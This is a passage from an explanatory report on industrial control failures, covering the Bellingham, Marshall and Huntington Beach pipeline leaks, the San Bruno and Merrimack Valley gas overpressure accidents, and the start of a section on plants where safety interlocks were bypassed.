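At Taum Sauk, the control system used a live but false level reading to determine when to stop the pumps, and the operator who stopped the last pump by hand relied on the same reading. At Bayamón, the control system had no live reading for Tank 409 and played no part in filling it. Workers read a dial once an hour, estimated the rest and moved the valves themselves.

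## Bellingham 1999 and Marshall 2010: pipeline control rooms during a rupture

Unlike the terminal at Bayamón, a pipeline control room has hundreds of live readings. They come from pump stations and valves that may be tens of miles apart, so the controller cannot go outside to check them. In June 1999 a petrol pipeline burst in Bellingham, Washington, while the control room's computer was barely responding, and three people died. In July 2010 an oil pipeline burst at Marshall, Michigan. The control room's computers were working, but controllers restarted the line twice before a gas-company worker called to report oil in a creek.

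### What a controller sees, and how software looks for leaks

A pipeline controller uses the SCADA system to watch readings and alarms from each station, start and stop pumps, open and close valves, and change pressure settings. Pipelines usually have no instruments between stations, so the controller has to infer a leak from readings on either side of it.

Computational leak detection does this with a running account of the liquid:

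missing volume = volume in − volume out − increase in the volume held in the pipe

The last term is needed because pressure slightly compresses the liquid and stretches the pipe, so for a while after a pump starts, more liquid goes in than comes out, even if the pipe is sound. More elaborate systems calculate the expected flow in each section from the measured pressures, temperatures and densities, and compare it with the flow meter readings.

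Small leaks take longer to detect than large ones. Suppose a line carries 400,000 gallons an hour, and errors in the meters and the calculation can total 2,000 gallons. A leak of half the flow loses that much in 36 seconds, but a leak of 1 per cent takes half an hour. The system at Marshall therefore totalled the imbalance over five minutes, 20 minutes and two hours, and had an alarm for each period.

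The calculation assumes that liquid fills the pipe. If the pressure somewhere falls low enough for the liquid to vaporise, a gap opens in the column of liquid, most often on high ground, where the pressure is lowest. Controllers call this column separation. When the pumps restart, liquid fills the gap, so for a time the calculation shows a loss although nothing has escaped.

### Bellingham: new records on a live computer

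The Olympic Pipe Line Company ran about 400 miles of pipeline from a control centre at Renton, near Seattle. One of its lines burst on the afternoon of 10 June 1999. The line's controller and his supervisor declined to speak to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American pipeline accidents, because of a criminal investigation. The NTSB therefore reconstructed the afternoon largely from computer logs and interviews with other employees, according to its report *Pipeline Rupture and Subsequent Fire in Bellingham, Washington, June 10, 1999* (2002).

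Olympic's SCADA system had a main computer and an identical backup that copied its database. Shortly before 3 p.m., a controller temporarily serving as system administrator began adding records for pump-vibration data to the main computer while it was running the pipeline. He had no formal training in the software. At about 3:10 the error log began to show faults. He checked the new records, found nothing wrong with them and left the room for about 15 minutes without warning the controllers.

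Meanwhile the controller was switching a delivery of petrol from one terminal to another. This normally raised the pressure, so controllers would start a second pump at Woodinville, an unattended station further down the line.

| Time (p.m.) | Pipeline | Interval between readings | Control room |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3:18–3:21 | Pressure rises; alarm at Allen station at 1,444 psi | 3 seconds, then about 30 | The command to start the Woodinville pump fails |
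| 3:21–3:24 | A pump at the Bayview terminal stops by itself | Over 400 seconds | The controller telephones Allen, where an electrician stops a pump by hand |
| 3:24–3:28 | Bayview shuts down and its inlet valve closes; pressure upstream jumps from 215 to 1,494 psi; the pipe bursts | Over 400 seconds, then briefly normal | The administrator switches to the backup |
| 3:29–3:42 | Pressure upstream of Bayview drops to 230 psi; most pumps have stopped | Almost no new readings | A second controller orders the Woodinville pump to stop |
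| 3:42–3:48 | The line is shut down | Normal, then about 100 seconds, then normal | The supervisor deletes the new records |

A single gap between readings covered most of the last few minutes before the rupture. Bayview shut down at 3:24:53, normal readings resumed at 3:27 for almost a minute, and the pipe burst at about 3:28. The NTSB could not determine how much of the logged information had appeared on the controllers' screens at the time.

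The backup did not help because it had copied the new records, and it never came up fully working. This was a common-cause failure.

Nobody has proved that the records caused the slowdown. Engineers later put deliberately faulty records into the database many times and could not reproduce the slowdown. The original records and one of the computer's logs for that period were gone. In *Bellingham, Washington, Control System Cyber Security Case Study*, Abrams and Weiss describe the administrator's part as open to question. The NTSB thought the database work was the likely cause, and the timing supports this. The main computer slowed down again after its restart and recovered at about the time the supervisor deleted the records, so the restart alone does not seem to have fixed the problem.

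### A gouged pipe and a valve that closed 41 times

The computer was only one of five causes the NTSB found. The first was a contractor's excavation in 1994, which left gouges in the pipe and thinned its wall by about a fifth where the rupture began. The second was Olympic's misjudgement of two later inspections. Tools sent through the pipe in 1996 and 1997 found anomalies near that spot, but the company decided not to dig.

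An undamaged pipe would very probably have survived the surge. The pressure at the break reached about 1,433 psi, just under the 1,440 psi that Olympic allowed there, and the pipe had held 1,820 psi in a 1966 test.

Two more causes were at the Bayview terminal, which had opened six months earlier, 23 miles downstream of the break. Its piping could take only 740 psi, so the inlet valve closed automatically at 700 psi. A relief valve was meant to divert petrol into a tank before the pressure got that high, but the manufacturer had misread the order and supplied one set for 100 psi. Olympic's staff replaced the spring, not realising that the new one was identical, and tightened it to 700 psi. This squeezed the spring so far that the valve could no longer open reliably, and in a laboratory test after the accident it stayed shut at nearly 800 psi. Olympic's mechanic had tested only the small pilot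 that controls the valve and had never checked that the valve itself opened.

The inlet valve closed 41 times in those six months because of high pressure in the terminal. Each closure cut off the flow while upstream pumps were still running, and 13 times the pressure upstream of the valve passed 1,000 psi. Olympic did not investigate, because the valve was working as designed.

These 41 closures are also the best evidence for the computer's part in the accident. With a responsive computer, controllers had kept the pressure behind the valve to 1,339 psi or less every time. On 10 June it reached about 1,500 psi. The NTSB concluded that a working system would probably have let the controller prevent the surge. Even so, the pipe burst below its permitted pressure, and the valve had been slamming shut about every four days, so the pipe might well have burst on another day.

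### Restarting into the break

At about 4:00 the controller asked whether he could restart the line, and his supervisor agreed. Under the company's manual, controllers had to find the cause of an unexpected valve closure before restarting. If no leak was apparent, they also had to test whether each segment held its pressure, but no such test appears in the NTSB's timeline.

The record of pressure behind the Bayview valve would have revealed the rupture. It showed the pressure shooting up to nearly 1,500 psi and collapsing within about a minute. The record was stored on the backup system and probably reached the working system at about 4:04, seven minutes before the controller reopened the valve. Olympic had not finished its Bayview screens, so he would have had to build a display to see it. He also had little reason to look, since the line had restarted safely after all the earlier closures.

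Pumping resumed at 4:16. The leak-detection software, which needed at least 15 minutes of data to produce a result, issued an alert at 4:29. Ninety seconds later the controller started another pump. The NTSB thinks he probably expected the line to be partly empty after the shutdown, which would have made the alert less believable. At about the same time, an Olympic employee on his way home called to report a smell of petrol at a creek. The controller began closing valves at 4:32.

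Olympic estimated that the restart accounted for a third of the 237,000 gallons that escaped. The petrol caught fire at 5:02 and burned along a mile and a half of creek. Two ten-year-old boys died of burns, and an 18-year-old man drowned after being overcome by the fumes.

The NTSB asked that pipeline companies test database changes on a separate computer first, which Olympic had begun to do. *Potential Service Interruptions in Supervisory Control and Data Acquisition Systems* advised companies to check that their systems had enough capacity for abnormal as well as normal operations. It was issued by the Research and Special Programs Administration (RSPA), the predecessor of today's regulator, the Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA).

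### Marshall: a rupture during a shutdown

The Canadian company Enbridge controlled its Line 6B from Edmonton, Alberta. The line carried crude oil 293 miles from Griffith, Indiana, to Sarnia, Ontario. On 25 July 2010 an operator was shutting it down for a planned ten hours when, at 5:58 p.m., a split more than six feet long opened in the pipe 0.6 miles downstream of the Marshall pump station. The NTSB's *Enbridge Incorporated Hazardous Liquid Pipeline Rupture and Release* (2012) traces the rupture to cracks and corrosion under the pipe's loosened coating. Enbridge had known of crack-like defects there since a 2005 inspection but had not repaired them.

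The rupture was hard to recognize because the Marshall station tripped within seconds of the operator's command to stop it, which made its alarms look like part of the shutdown. Within five minutes, the leak-detection system gave its five-minute alarm, the one for the largest leaks. An analyst whose job was to interpret these alarms attributed it to column separation. The alarm then cleared, as it always did once a line stopped, because there was no longer any flow to compare. The operators thought this meant the problem had gone away, although the pressure at Marshall stayed at zero.

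The staff had good reasons to suspect column separation. One analyst told investigators that it explained three in five of the calls on a typical shift. It also looked the same as a rupture on the leak-detection display, since oil pouring out of a pipe leaves a gap in the liquid too. According to Enbridge's instructions, the software was unreliable when a gap was present. A large rupture could therefore set off the alarm and also give the staff a reason to disregard it.

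The evidence against column separation was more specific to Marshall. The land there is fairly flat, rising at most 100 feet before the next station. Enbridge had recorded only three column-separation alarms on Line 6B in the year before the accident, none of them near Marshall. Just before the rupture, the operator had also raised the holding pressure at the next terminal from 50 to 200 psi, which should have helped keep the line full.

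### Two restarts and a ten-minute rule

The night shift took over at about 8 p.m. The new operator later said that nobody had mentioned the alarms, and Enbridge did not require a written handover. At 4:04 a.m. the operator restarted the line, and eight minutes later the five-minute alarm came back. The pressure downstream of Marshall stayed below 1 psi.

Enbridge already required operators to shut a line down if they could not explain an abnormal reading within ten minutes. It introduced the rule after one of its pipelines burst at Grand Rapids, Minnesota, in 1991 and spilled 1.7 million gallons. Staff in the Edmonton control centre had blamed column separation and faulty instruments, and had kept pumping for more than an hour.

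At Marshall, a supervisor used a draft procedure that allowed extra time to fill a known gap before the ten minutes began. The supervisor estimated that this would take 20 minutes, but the line ran for about an hour. Oil entered the line at about 396,000 gallons an hour, yet the Sarnia terminal had received only 71,062 gallons. The operator told a colleague at the terminal that either the line had drained during the shutdown "or else I'm leaking".

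The missing volume alone did not rule out a gap, but the pressure was evidence against one. A mile of this pipe holds about 187,000 gallons, so the roughly 683,000 gallons that Enbridge pumped in during its two attempts would have filled a little over three and a half miles of empty pipe, which is conceivable on a 293-mile line. But the pressure should recover as a gap fills, and at Marshall it never rose above 4 psi. Enbridge's own procedures required staff to treat the line as leaking if the volumes differed by more than 10 per cent or if the pressure did not rise to match the imbalance, and both conditions applied.

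The control room staff restarted the line instead. In a call at 6:35, the analyst described the alarm as "false" because the software was unreliable when there was a gap in the liquid in the line, and the on-call supervisor suggested another attempt. The control room expected its analysts to say whether an alarm was valid or false. Under the analysts' own flowchart, which used neither word, they were supposed to report that the software was unreliable and leave the decision to the operator. After the accident, the analyst said that the operator had been responsible for judging from the pressures whether there was a leak.

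The second attempt, from 7:20 to 7:52, also failed. On the next shift an operator looked back through the data, saw the sudden pressure drop from the evening before, and told a supervisor. At 10:16 another supervisor asked the regional manager whether to send somebody to walk the line. The manager did not think this was necessary, arguing that people would have noticed a rupture and reported it, and was willing to let the control room try a third time.

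People had been calling the local emergency number about the smell since 9:25 the previous evening. Firefighters had searched for the source and found nothing, and the calls had not reached Enbridge. The gas-company worker called at 11:17 a.m., more than 17 hours after the rupture, and an operator closed the valves on either side of the break within about a minute.

The pipeline spilled 843,444 gallons, and the NTSB attributed 81 per cent of that to the two restarts. Nobody died, but around 320 people reported symptoms, and by 2012 the clean-up had cost more than $767 million.

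The NTSB blamed inadequate training for the delay. Enbridge had used a simulator to train its operators to spot leaks, but the simulator did not produce leak-detection alarms, and the company did not formally train operators, analysts and supervisors as a team. These gaps in training explain the errors better than any lack of information, because the zero pressure and the missing oil were both on record before the second restart, and several employees had said that it might be a leak.

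### The 2005 study and the control-room rule

The NTSB had already studied the problem in *Supervisory Control and Data Acquisition (SCADA) in Liquid Pipelines*, adopted in 2005. Staff reviewed 13 liquid-pipeline accidents from 1992 to 2004, surveyed pipeline companies and visited control rooms. In ten of the accidents, some aspect of the SCADA system had made the outcome worse, mainly because controllers took longer to recognise the leak. This proportion may not hold for leaks in general, because the NTSB investigates only a small number of serious ones. The findings do suggest that Bellingham was unusual, because the computer there helped to cause the rupture as well as the delay.

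The study found room for improvement in screen graphics, alarm management, controller training, controller fatigue and leak detection. In its *Safety Recommendation* (2005), a letter to PHMSA, the NTSB asked for a common standard for graphics, regular reviews of alarms, and training with simulated leaks. It also asked for fatigue data in accident reports, and for computer-based leak detection on all liquid lines unless an engineering analysis showed that a line did not need it.

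PHMSA issued a control-room management rule in late 2009. It requires companies to define controllers' responsibilities, give them adequate information, manage alarms, limit fatigue and train them for abnormal conditions. The rule came too late to be tested at Marshall. Companies had until August 2011 to write their fatigue procedures, for example, and until February 2012 to put them into practice.

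### Huntington Beach 2021: eight leak alarms

The leak off Huntington Beach, California, on 1 October 2021 was a fairer test. Beta Offshore's San Pedro Bay Pipeline carried crude oil about 17 miles from the Elly platform to a pump station on shore. Ships' anchors had struck and displaced the pipe during a storm in January, but nobody had told the company. A crack had slowly grown through the pipe wall. The first leak alarm sounded at 4:10 p.m.

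According to the NTSB's *Anchor Strike of Underwater Pipeline and Eventual Crude Oil Release* (2024), the controllers assumed the leak alarm was false. A fault on the platform that afternoon had filled the line with a mixture that was 50 per cent water instead of the usual 0.5 per cent, and they thought this had disrupted the software. They had also been getting frequent alarms for lost communication with the shore. The leak-detection system gave the wrong location, "Mile 0", which meant the platform. Staff searched the platform several times and found no leak.

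Over the next 14 hours, the controllers stopped the pump after each of eight alarms and restarted it seven times after waiting or checking something. The pump ran for about half of that time.

Soon after midnight the crew began checking for a leak by hand. They compared the meters at both ends of the line for two hours and calculated that 16 to 20 barrels an hour were going missing. This was strong evidence of a leak, and it did not depend on the software they distrusted. They stopped the pump and sent a boat to search the route in the dark with a spotlight. When the boat's crew reported nothing, the controller restarted the line. The final shutdown came at 6:04 a.m., and two hours later the boat's crew saw the oil in daylight.

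As at Marshall, people outside the company noticed signs of the leak first. A ship's crew reported a sheen on the water to the Coast Guard on the first evening, and a satellite image showed a possible slick, but neither report reached Beta. The pipeline lost about 588 barrels (25,000 gallons), and the spill caused an estimated $160 million in damage.

The rule did not stop this company's controllers from explaining away repeated leak alarms nearly ten years after it took effect, and the NTSB again found that controllers had not had enough training. After five of the eight alarms, they let the pump run for about half an hour or longer. The spill was smaller than Enbridge's mainly because oil escaped far more slowly through this crack than through the six-foot split at Marshall. Determining whether the rule has shortened responses elsewhere would require response times from many pipelines,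 including those where controllers shut down promptly and no investigation followed.

The NTSB's main proposal for pipeline companies after Huntington Beach was a safety management system, a formal programme for finding and correcting a company's own weaknesses. The NTSB safety alert *Pipeline Safety Management Systems* says that companies with such a system run 85 per cent of pipeline mileage, and that smaller companies have been slower to adopt one. It argues that a system could have ensured that Beta's staff were properly trained. The control-room rule already required training, so the benefit would depend on whether a voluntary programme could get a small company to provide training when a legal requirement had not.

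## San Bruno 2010 and Merrimack Valley 2018: gas regulators that acted on false pressures

Staff at Marshall explained away a real low pressure, whereas in two American gas accidents valves opened automatically in response to a low pressure that did not exist in the pipes they were feeding. In 2010, a gas pipeline burst in San Bruno, California, killing eight people, after an electrical fault let its pressure rise. The false pressure was only the trigger, and the main cause was a defective weld dating from 1956. In September 2018, a false pressure directly caused the accident in the Merrimack Valley, Massachusetts, where gas at several times its normal pressure flowed into homes and the fires and explosions killed one person.

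### How a regulator works

Gas companies move gas at high pressure and reduce the pressure before the gas reaches a stove or boiler. They do this with a pressure regulator, a valve that adjusts itself to keep the pressure downstream of it steady. In a simple design, a spring pushes on one side of a flexible diaphragm to open the valve. A thin pipe called a sensing line connects the other side to the downstream main, so that gas pressure pushes the valve shut:

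net opening force = spring force − (sensed pressure × area of the diaphragm)

Suppose the diaphragm measures 100 square inches and the main should be at 0.43 psi. The gas pushes on the diaphragm with 43 pounds of force, and a technician sets the spring to match. When people light their stoves and the pressure drops to 0.33 psi, the gas pushes with only 33 pounds. The spring now pushes 10 pounds harder than the gas, so it opens the valve wider until the pressure recovers.

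This works only if the sensing line is attached to the pipe that the regulator feeds. If it is attached to a different pipe that is slowly emptying, the regulator opens, but the extra gas doesn't reach that pipe. The sensed pressure keeps falling, and the regulator keeps opening until it is fully open. This happens even when the regulator is working correctly, and a regulator that had seized would have been safer.

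### Merrimack Valley: a low-pressure network

Columbia Gas of Massachusetts, a subsidiary of the energy company NiSource, supplied the area through iron mains dating from the early 1900s. According to the NTSB's *Overpressurization of Natural Gas Distribution System, Explosions, and Fires in Merrimack Valley* (2019), 14 regulator stations cut the pressure from about 75 psi to 12 inches of water column, a little under half a psi.

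The low-pressure network in the Merrimack Valley supplied gas at the pressure appliances use, so the houses had no regulators of their own. Whatever pressure a regulator station let through went straight to the stoves and boilers. In a high-pressure network, each house has a regulator and a device that protects the appliances if the regulator fails. High-pressure networks are safer in this respect, because a fault in the street main is unlikely to reach many homes.

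Each station had two regulators in series. The worker regulator normally controlled the pressure, and the monitor regulator was a backup in case the worker failed. Each regulator had its own sensing line.

### 13 September 2018

Columbia Gas was replacing the iron main under South Union Street in Lawrence with a plastic one. A contractor had laid the plastic main by late 2016 and the company had connected it to the old one, so both held gas at the same pressure. The sensing lines of the Winthrop Avenue regulator station were still on the iron main, which did no harm while the two mains were connected.

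On 13 September, four contractors and a Columbia Gas coordinator were working about half a mile north of the station. They checked that the pressure was normal. Shortly before 4 p.m. they closed the valves on a two-inch bypass pipe between the mains and cut the pipe, which isolated the iron main.

| Stage | Iron main (sensed by the regulators) | Plastic main (feeding homes) | Winthrop Avenue regulators |
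|---|---|---|---|
| Before the crew closed the bypass | Normal | Normal | Holding the pressure steady |
| Just after | Falling, with no gas coming in | Rising | Both opening |
| Within minutes | Still falling | Above the readings the crew expected; a fitting blows off | Both fully open |
| About 4:30 p.m. | Cut off from the network | Flow from the station subsides | A technician lowers both set points and shuts the regulators off |

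NiSource monitored the network from Columbus, Ohio. Its SCADA system recorded a sudden rise in pressure at 3:57 p.m. The first high-pressure alarm came at 4:04 from South Lawrence, at 15.02 inches (25 per cent above normal), and the second at 4:05 from Andover, at 16.94 inches (41 per cent above normal). The controller acknowledged both and telephoned the on-call technician at 4:06.

The controller could do little else, because the system displayed pressures but could not operate valves. Technicians had to drive out and check the 14 stations. Lawrence's fire department was called out at 4:11, and at about 4:30 one of the technicians heard gas rushing through the Winthrop Avenue regulators.

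Remote valves might have saved much of the 26 minutes between the first alarm and when the technician intervened. But the controller would still have had to work out which station was at fault, or shut down all 14 and cut off more than 8,000 customers. An automatic valve at each station, with its own sensor on the main that fed the homes, would have made that decision unnecessary.

At 5:19 p.m. a Columbia Gas manager and a pipefitter measured 2.5 psi in a house near the work site. That is about 69 inches of water column, nearly six times the normal pressure. The technician had already shut off the Winthrop Avenue regulators, so the peak may well have been higher. At 7:24 p.m. staff finished closing the valves to shut down the network.

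Most of the damage came from fires that started at gas appliances, though several homes exploded. The accident damaged 131 buildings and destroyed at least five homes. Leonel Rondon, 18, died when a house exploded and its chimney fell on the vehicle he was sitting in. Twenty-two people went to hospital, including three firefighters. Officials asked more than 50,000 people to leave their homes, and most customers in the affected areas got their gas back within the next three months.

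### Why the second regulator did not help

The monitor regulator could have limited the pressure if the worker regulator had jammed open. But its sensing line was attached to the same iron main as the worker's, so the false pressure opened both regulators together, a common-cause failure. A third regulator sensing the iron main would have opened too, while a single regulator sensing the plastic main would have held the pressure down.

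The station nevertheless met the federal rules, which required that no single incident disable both the regulator and its back-up. The rules gave as examples an explosion in the station's vault and damage by a vehicle, both of which involve physical damage at the station. In Lawrence, a crew working half a mile from the station carried out its instructions correctly, and the NTSB tested the regulators and found that they had worked as designed.

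Investigators had seen the same failure before. In August 1977, a gas company in El Paso, Texas, was replacing part of an iron main and isolated the section that held the sensing lines. The regulators opened, and gas at 20 psi entered a network meant for less than half a psi, affecting more than 750 customers' lines but killing nobody. In 1982, a backhoe tore off a regulator's sensing line in Centralia, Missouri, causing fires and other damage that destroyed 12 buildings. The NTSB counted seven accidents since 1969 in which high-pressure gas had entered a low-pressure network.

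NiSource also knew of the danger. In 2014 one of its crews in Kentucky narrowly missed a sensing line while digging, without knowing what it was. The following year the company warned in a notice that breaking a sensing line, or isolating it from its regulator, could overpressurize the network and "may lead to a catastrophic event". It required crews to consult the Measurement and Regulation department, which maintained the regulators, before digging within 25 feet of a station. The requirement did not apply to the South Union Street crew, which was more than 2,000 feet away.

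### How the plan passed its reviews

The field engineer who planned the project had about a year's experience when he started it in 2015. He worked mostly from the company's digital map. Neither the map nor the drawings of the pipes at the regulator stations showed sensing lines. Columbia Gas had the information, but it was spread over six sets of records, one of which technicians carried in their vehicles. For older stations, even the specialists were unsure where the lines were. A supervisor in Measurement and Regulation told investigators that his staff couldn't help mark the lines "because we don't know where they are".

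The plan then went through a constructability review, which is supposed to catch errors and omissions before work begins. Engineering and construction had to sign the form, but Measurement and Regulation did not. Other staff signed forms in March 2016, January 2017 and December 2017, but nobody from that department did. Three levels of engineering managers also approved the project. They told investigators that they did not check each step of a work package, and the director said this was especially true of routine jobs.

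Several people knew that the sensing lines had to move, but no one wrote a work order for it. In October 2016 the construction leader wrote to a colleague in Measurement and Regulation that the project would "eventually" move them to the new pipe. He then signed the next two reviews, neither of which mentioned the lines. A contract inspector later swore that he and the construction leader had agreed to discuss the move once the project was further along. The field engineer swore that he had raised sensing lines with Measurement and Regulation and left believing that his department had nothing more to do.

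The crew therefore had no instruction to follow. It had used the same type of work package for 12 earlier connections on the street, but this was the first job that involved abandoning the iron main.

NiSource partly blamed the city of Lawrence, whose restrictions had held up the work for more than a year. By the time it resumed, nearly everyone on the project had been replaced, and the people who left had not passed on what they knew. The NTSB replied that the delay made no difference, since the plan lacked the step from the beginning and would have caused the same accident two years earlier. This is probably too strong, because the NTSB's own analysis mentions that the right employees were absent because of the delay, and one of them might have stopped the job in 2016. Even then, the company would have been relying on a particular person to remember the step, which is not a reliable safeguard.

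The NTSB thought that a failure modes and effects analysis would have exposed the problem. In this method, engineers ask how each part of a system could fail and trace what would follow. For the sensing lines, they would have needed to ask only what the regulators would do if the pressure in a line fell to zero.

### San Bruno: the trigger and the weld

On 9 September 2010, workers at the Pacific Gas and Electric Company (PG&E) were replacing part of a back-up power supply at the Milpitas Terminal, about 39 miles from San Bruno. The NTSB's *Preliminary Report* (2010) states that the supply's output, which should have been 24 volts, fell to about 7 volts or less, and that the valve controlling pressure in the Line 132 pipeline lost its electronic signal. The state regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), traces the fault one step further back, to the devices that measured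 the pressure. It says that a short circuit at 5:21 p.m. cut their power, which made the regulating valves open fully.

A controller would respond this way if its logic treated the zero current from a dead transmitter as low pressure rather than a fault.

The pressure reached at least 396 psi at Milpitas. PG&E put the line's maximum allowable pressure at 400 psi, so a sound pipe should have held. At 6:11 p.m. a 28-foot section burst out of the ground in a residential street. The gas caught fire, destroying 38 homes and damaging 70.

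The NTSB's full investigation report, *Pacific Gas and Electric Company Natural Gas Transmission Pipeline Rupture and Fire* (2011), attributes the rupture to PG&E's poor quality control in 1956, when the company installed a badly welded section with a visible flaw in its seam. The flaw grew over decades until a rise in pressure broke the pipe. PG&E's inspection programme should have found the flaw, but the company relied on incomplete records and chose an inspection method that could not detect seam defects. Federal and state rules also exempted older pipelines from a pressure test that would probably have revealed the defect. The Los Angeles Times' *San Bruno pipeline explosion* reports that NTSB board member Robert Sumwalt accepted that the weld might be the technical explanation but called the disaster "an organizational accident".

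The upset at Milpitas was still avoidable. PG&E required a clearance form for such work. The form for this job warned that the terminal would not function normally but did not explain how, and the space for the sequence of operations was blank. The control centre approved the form anyway. At 3:36 and 4:03 p.m. a technician at Milpitas telephoned the controllers to ask how the valves would behave if they lost power and whether the station could run in bypass. Someone should have settled these questions before the work began. With a proper plan, staff could have lowered the pressure upstream or locked the valves in position for the day. The NTSB also found that single faults could disable critical components at the terminal.

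### Ninety-five minutes of burning gas

The valves opened at about 5:22, and the workers at Milpitas learned of it three minutes later from a controller in San Francisco who had seen the alarms. They agreed to lower the set points of the back-up monitor valves. When the pressure stayed high, the controllers also reduced it on the incoming lines. During that hour, one operator told a colleague at Milpitas, "We're screwed, we're screwed," according to call logs quoted by CBS News. The NTSB considered the response to the high pressure appropriate.

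After the rupture the controllers had two emergencies and were slow to see that they were connected. Staff at another PG&E centre had to tell them that the pressure was collapsing at Martin Station, on the far side of the break. One controller later said that he had known within seven minutes that Line 132 had broken. At 6:53 a second controller told a supervisor that the break was "absolutely" on that line, but at 6:55 a third agreed with a superintendent at the scene that a smaller local pipe must have failed. Nobody was in charge of collecting the information, and the controllers spent much of their time briefing other PG&E staff by telephone.

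Meanwhile, two mechanics had come in to a company yard on their own initiative at 6:35. At 7:06, without orders, they decided to go and shut the valves. They closed the valve south of the break by hand at 7:30 and the northern one at 7:46. The control centre could have shut valves at Martin Station remotely, but a controller preferred to wait for the mechanics so that fewer customers would lose gas. The centre closed the Martin Station valves at about 7:29, after a supervisor at the scene asked it to.

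The gas burned for 95 minutes, which the NTSB called excessive. Firefighters could not get near the flames, and heat spread the fire between houses. PG&E had argued in a 2006 memorandum that remote or automatic valves would do little for safety, because most damage occurs in the first 30 seconds after a rupture. After San Bruno, a PG&E manager acknowledged that remote valves could have stopped the gas about an hour sooner.

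An automatic valve would have closed without a decision from the control centre. The pressure at Martin Station dropped from 386 to 200 psi in three minutes, more than enough to trip one. Companies worried that such valves would also close during harmless pressure swings, the same concern about false trips that had led to weaker protection at Taum Sauk. Newer designs alert the controller when they are about to close and allow an override. This reduces false closures but again relies on a controller who may not understand what is happening.

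### What the rules now require

After San Bruno, the NTSB asked PHMSA, the federal pipeline regulator, to require automatic or remote valves on gas transmission lines in populated areas, SCADA systems that help controllers locate a break, and an immediate call from the control room to the local emergency number. PHMSA later issued a rule that requires remote or automatic valves, or an equivalent technology, on most new and entirely replaced gas and liquid pipelines at least six inches in diameter. The rule does not require companies to add these valves to an old line that they have not replaced, as Line 132 was in 2010.

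After the Merrimack Valley accident, the NTSB asked PHMSA to require overpressure protection on low-pressure networks "that cannot be defeated by a single operator error or equipment failure". It also asked 34 states to require a licensed professional engineer to approve plans for gas projects, as Massachusetts began to do within four months of the accident. A licence alone would not have been enough in Lawrence, because two of the managers who signed off the South Union Street project were licensed engineers, but neither was directly responsible for its design or checked every step.

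NiSource has since mapped the sensing lines at all 2,072 of its low-pressure regulator runs and said in 2019 that it was installing automatic pressure-control equipment on every low-pressure network. The rebuilt Merrimack Valley network runs at high pressure, with a regulator at each house.

Federal requirements have taken much longer. Congress ordered new rules in 2020, and PHMSA proposed them in 2023. An advisory committee endorsed the main proposals in May 2026, mostly with conditions, but PHMSA had still not published the final rule that November. The training company ITS (2026) reported that Erin Kurilla of the American Public Gas Association expected the rule in the second quarter of 2027, with the most demanding parts taking effect around January 2028.

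Under the proposal, companies would have to keep records of where sensing lines run and review the effects of any significant change to pressure control. A qualified person would also have to watch the gas pressure during construction work that could overpressurize a network. Monitoring alone would have achieved little in Lawrence. The crew had a gauge on the plastic main and saw the pressure climb within minutes, but the regulators were half a mile away and nobody was with them.

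The central proposal is a second form of overpressure protection, with remote monitoring, at every low-pressure station that a company builds, replaces or relocates. *The Distribution Rule Advances* (Speicher, 2026) reports that PHMSA is considering letting companies use the same method of protection twice. Winthrop Avenue already had that arrangement, with two regulators. A second device of the same kind would meet the NTSB's request only if its sensing line ran to a different pipe, or if the company could show that no single job would cut both lines off from the gas they were supposed to measure.

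## Bayer CropScience 2008 and other plants where interlocks were bypassed

Some plants have had accidents because people switched off an interlock that would probably have worked, unlike the gas regulators in the Merrimack Valley, which were in service but acted on a false pressure. On 28 August 2008 a vessel exploded at Bayer CropScience's plant in Institute, West Virginia, killing two employees. Two interlocks should have kept the vessel's feed valve shut, but both were out of action. In 2004 an operator at Formosa Plastics in Illiopolis, Illinois, overrode an interlock, which led to an explosion that killed five people. At Kuraray America in Pasadena, Texas, a disabled interlock was one of many failures behind a fire that injured 23 people in 2018.

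### Why plants bypass interlocks

Some trips can prevent a plant from starting. A refinery furnace, for example, has a trip that cuts off the burner gas when liquid stops flowing through its tubes, because tubes without flow overheat and burst. Before start-up there is no flow, so the trip is already active, and operators may have to bypass it until the flow is steady.

Plants also bypass trips to test or repair a sensor without shutting down, or to keep running after an instrument has failed. Others do it to avoid nuisance trips, which rough weather alone can cause on an offshore platform. The Center for Chemical Process Safety, an industry body, also lists troubleshooting, higher production and convenience as reasons.

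A managed bypass needs an end time and authorisation from someone who knows enough to judge the risk. Another measure has to do the interlock's job during the bypass. The bypass also has to be visible to everyone running the plant, including the next shift.

Deshpande, in *Safety Instrumented Bypass Management*, describes how Total's refinery at Port Arthur, Texas, manages interlock bypasses. If a tank's high-level trip fails, the operator must first confirm from other evidence that the instrument is at fault and the tank is not overfull. During the bypass, the operator checks that the delivery is going to the right tank, that the tank has room for it, and that the level is rising as fast as the inflow implies. The authorisation form stays on display at the control panel, and each shift tells the next about the bypass. After 60 hours, or five shifts, the bypass needs fresh authorisation or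 a longer-term plan. The refinery forbids bypasses when nobody knows the cause of an upset.

Start-up bypasses at Port Arthur do not need the risk-assessment form. Deshpande reasons that the trip is already active and that the start-up procedure provides the extra monitoring. This makes sense only if the crew follows the start-up procedure, and the crew at Bayer did not follow theirs.

A time limit on a bypass can also fail if operators can get round it. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers bulletin *An Interlock Bypass Bites Again* (2025) describes a Dutch refinery that programmed a furnace's low-flow bypass to end after five minutes but left the old, untimed bypass switches in the plant. Operators who found five minutes too short kept using them. In August 2017 the flow stopped during an untimed bypass. The burners kept firing, a tube burst, and more than 100 tonnes of flammable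 liquid escaped and burned in the furnace. Nobody was hurt, but the unit was out of use for about a year. The refinery's technical staff later concluded that five minutes had been enough, and they changed the untimed switches to require a supervisor's key.

### Bayer's residue treater and its weak heater

Bayer's unit made the insecticide methomyl in a solvent. Most of the methomyl crystallized, and the plant recovered most of the solvent. The remaining waste normally contained about 22 per cent methomyl, which the plant had to reduce to 0.5 per cent before it could burn the waste as boiler fuel. Heat broke the methomyl down in the residue treater, a 4,500-gallon pressure vessel.

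Methomyl gives off heat as it breaks down, and it breaks down faster when it is hotter or more concentrated. According to the CSB's *Pesticide Chemical Runaway Reaction Pressure Vessel Explosion* (2011), operators were therefore supposed to fill the treater to about 30 per cent with clean solvent, circulate the solvent through a heater until it reached 135°C (275°F), and only then let in the waste. The hot solvent diluted the methomyl, broke it down as it arrived, and absorbed the heat. In a cold vessel, the methomyl would build up instead.

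Interlocks kept the feed valve shut if the treater was too cold, if its pressure was too high, or if no liquid was circulating. But operators told investigators that the heater could reach only about 130°C. When the treater was five to ten degrees short of the minimum, some of them would bypass the temperature interlock, open the feed valve by hand, and let the reaction supply the remaining heat.

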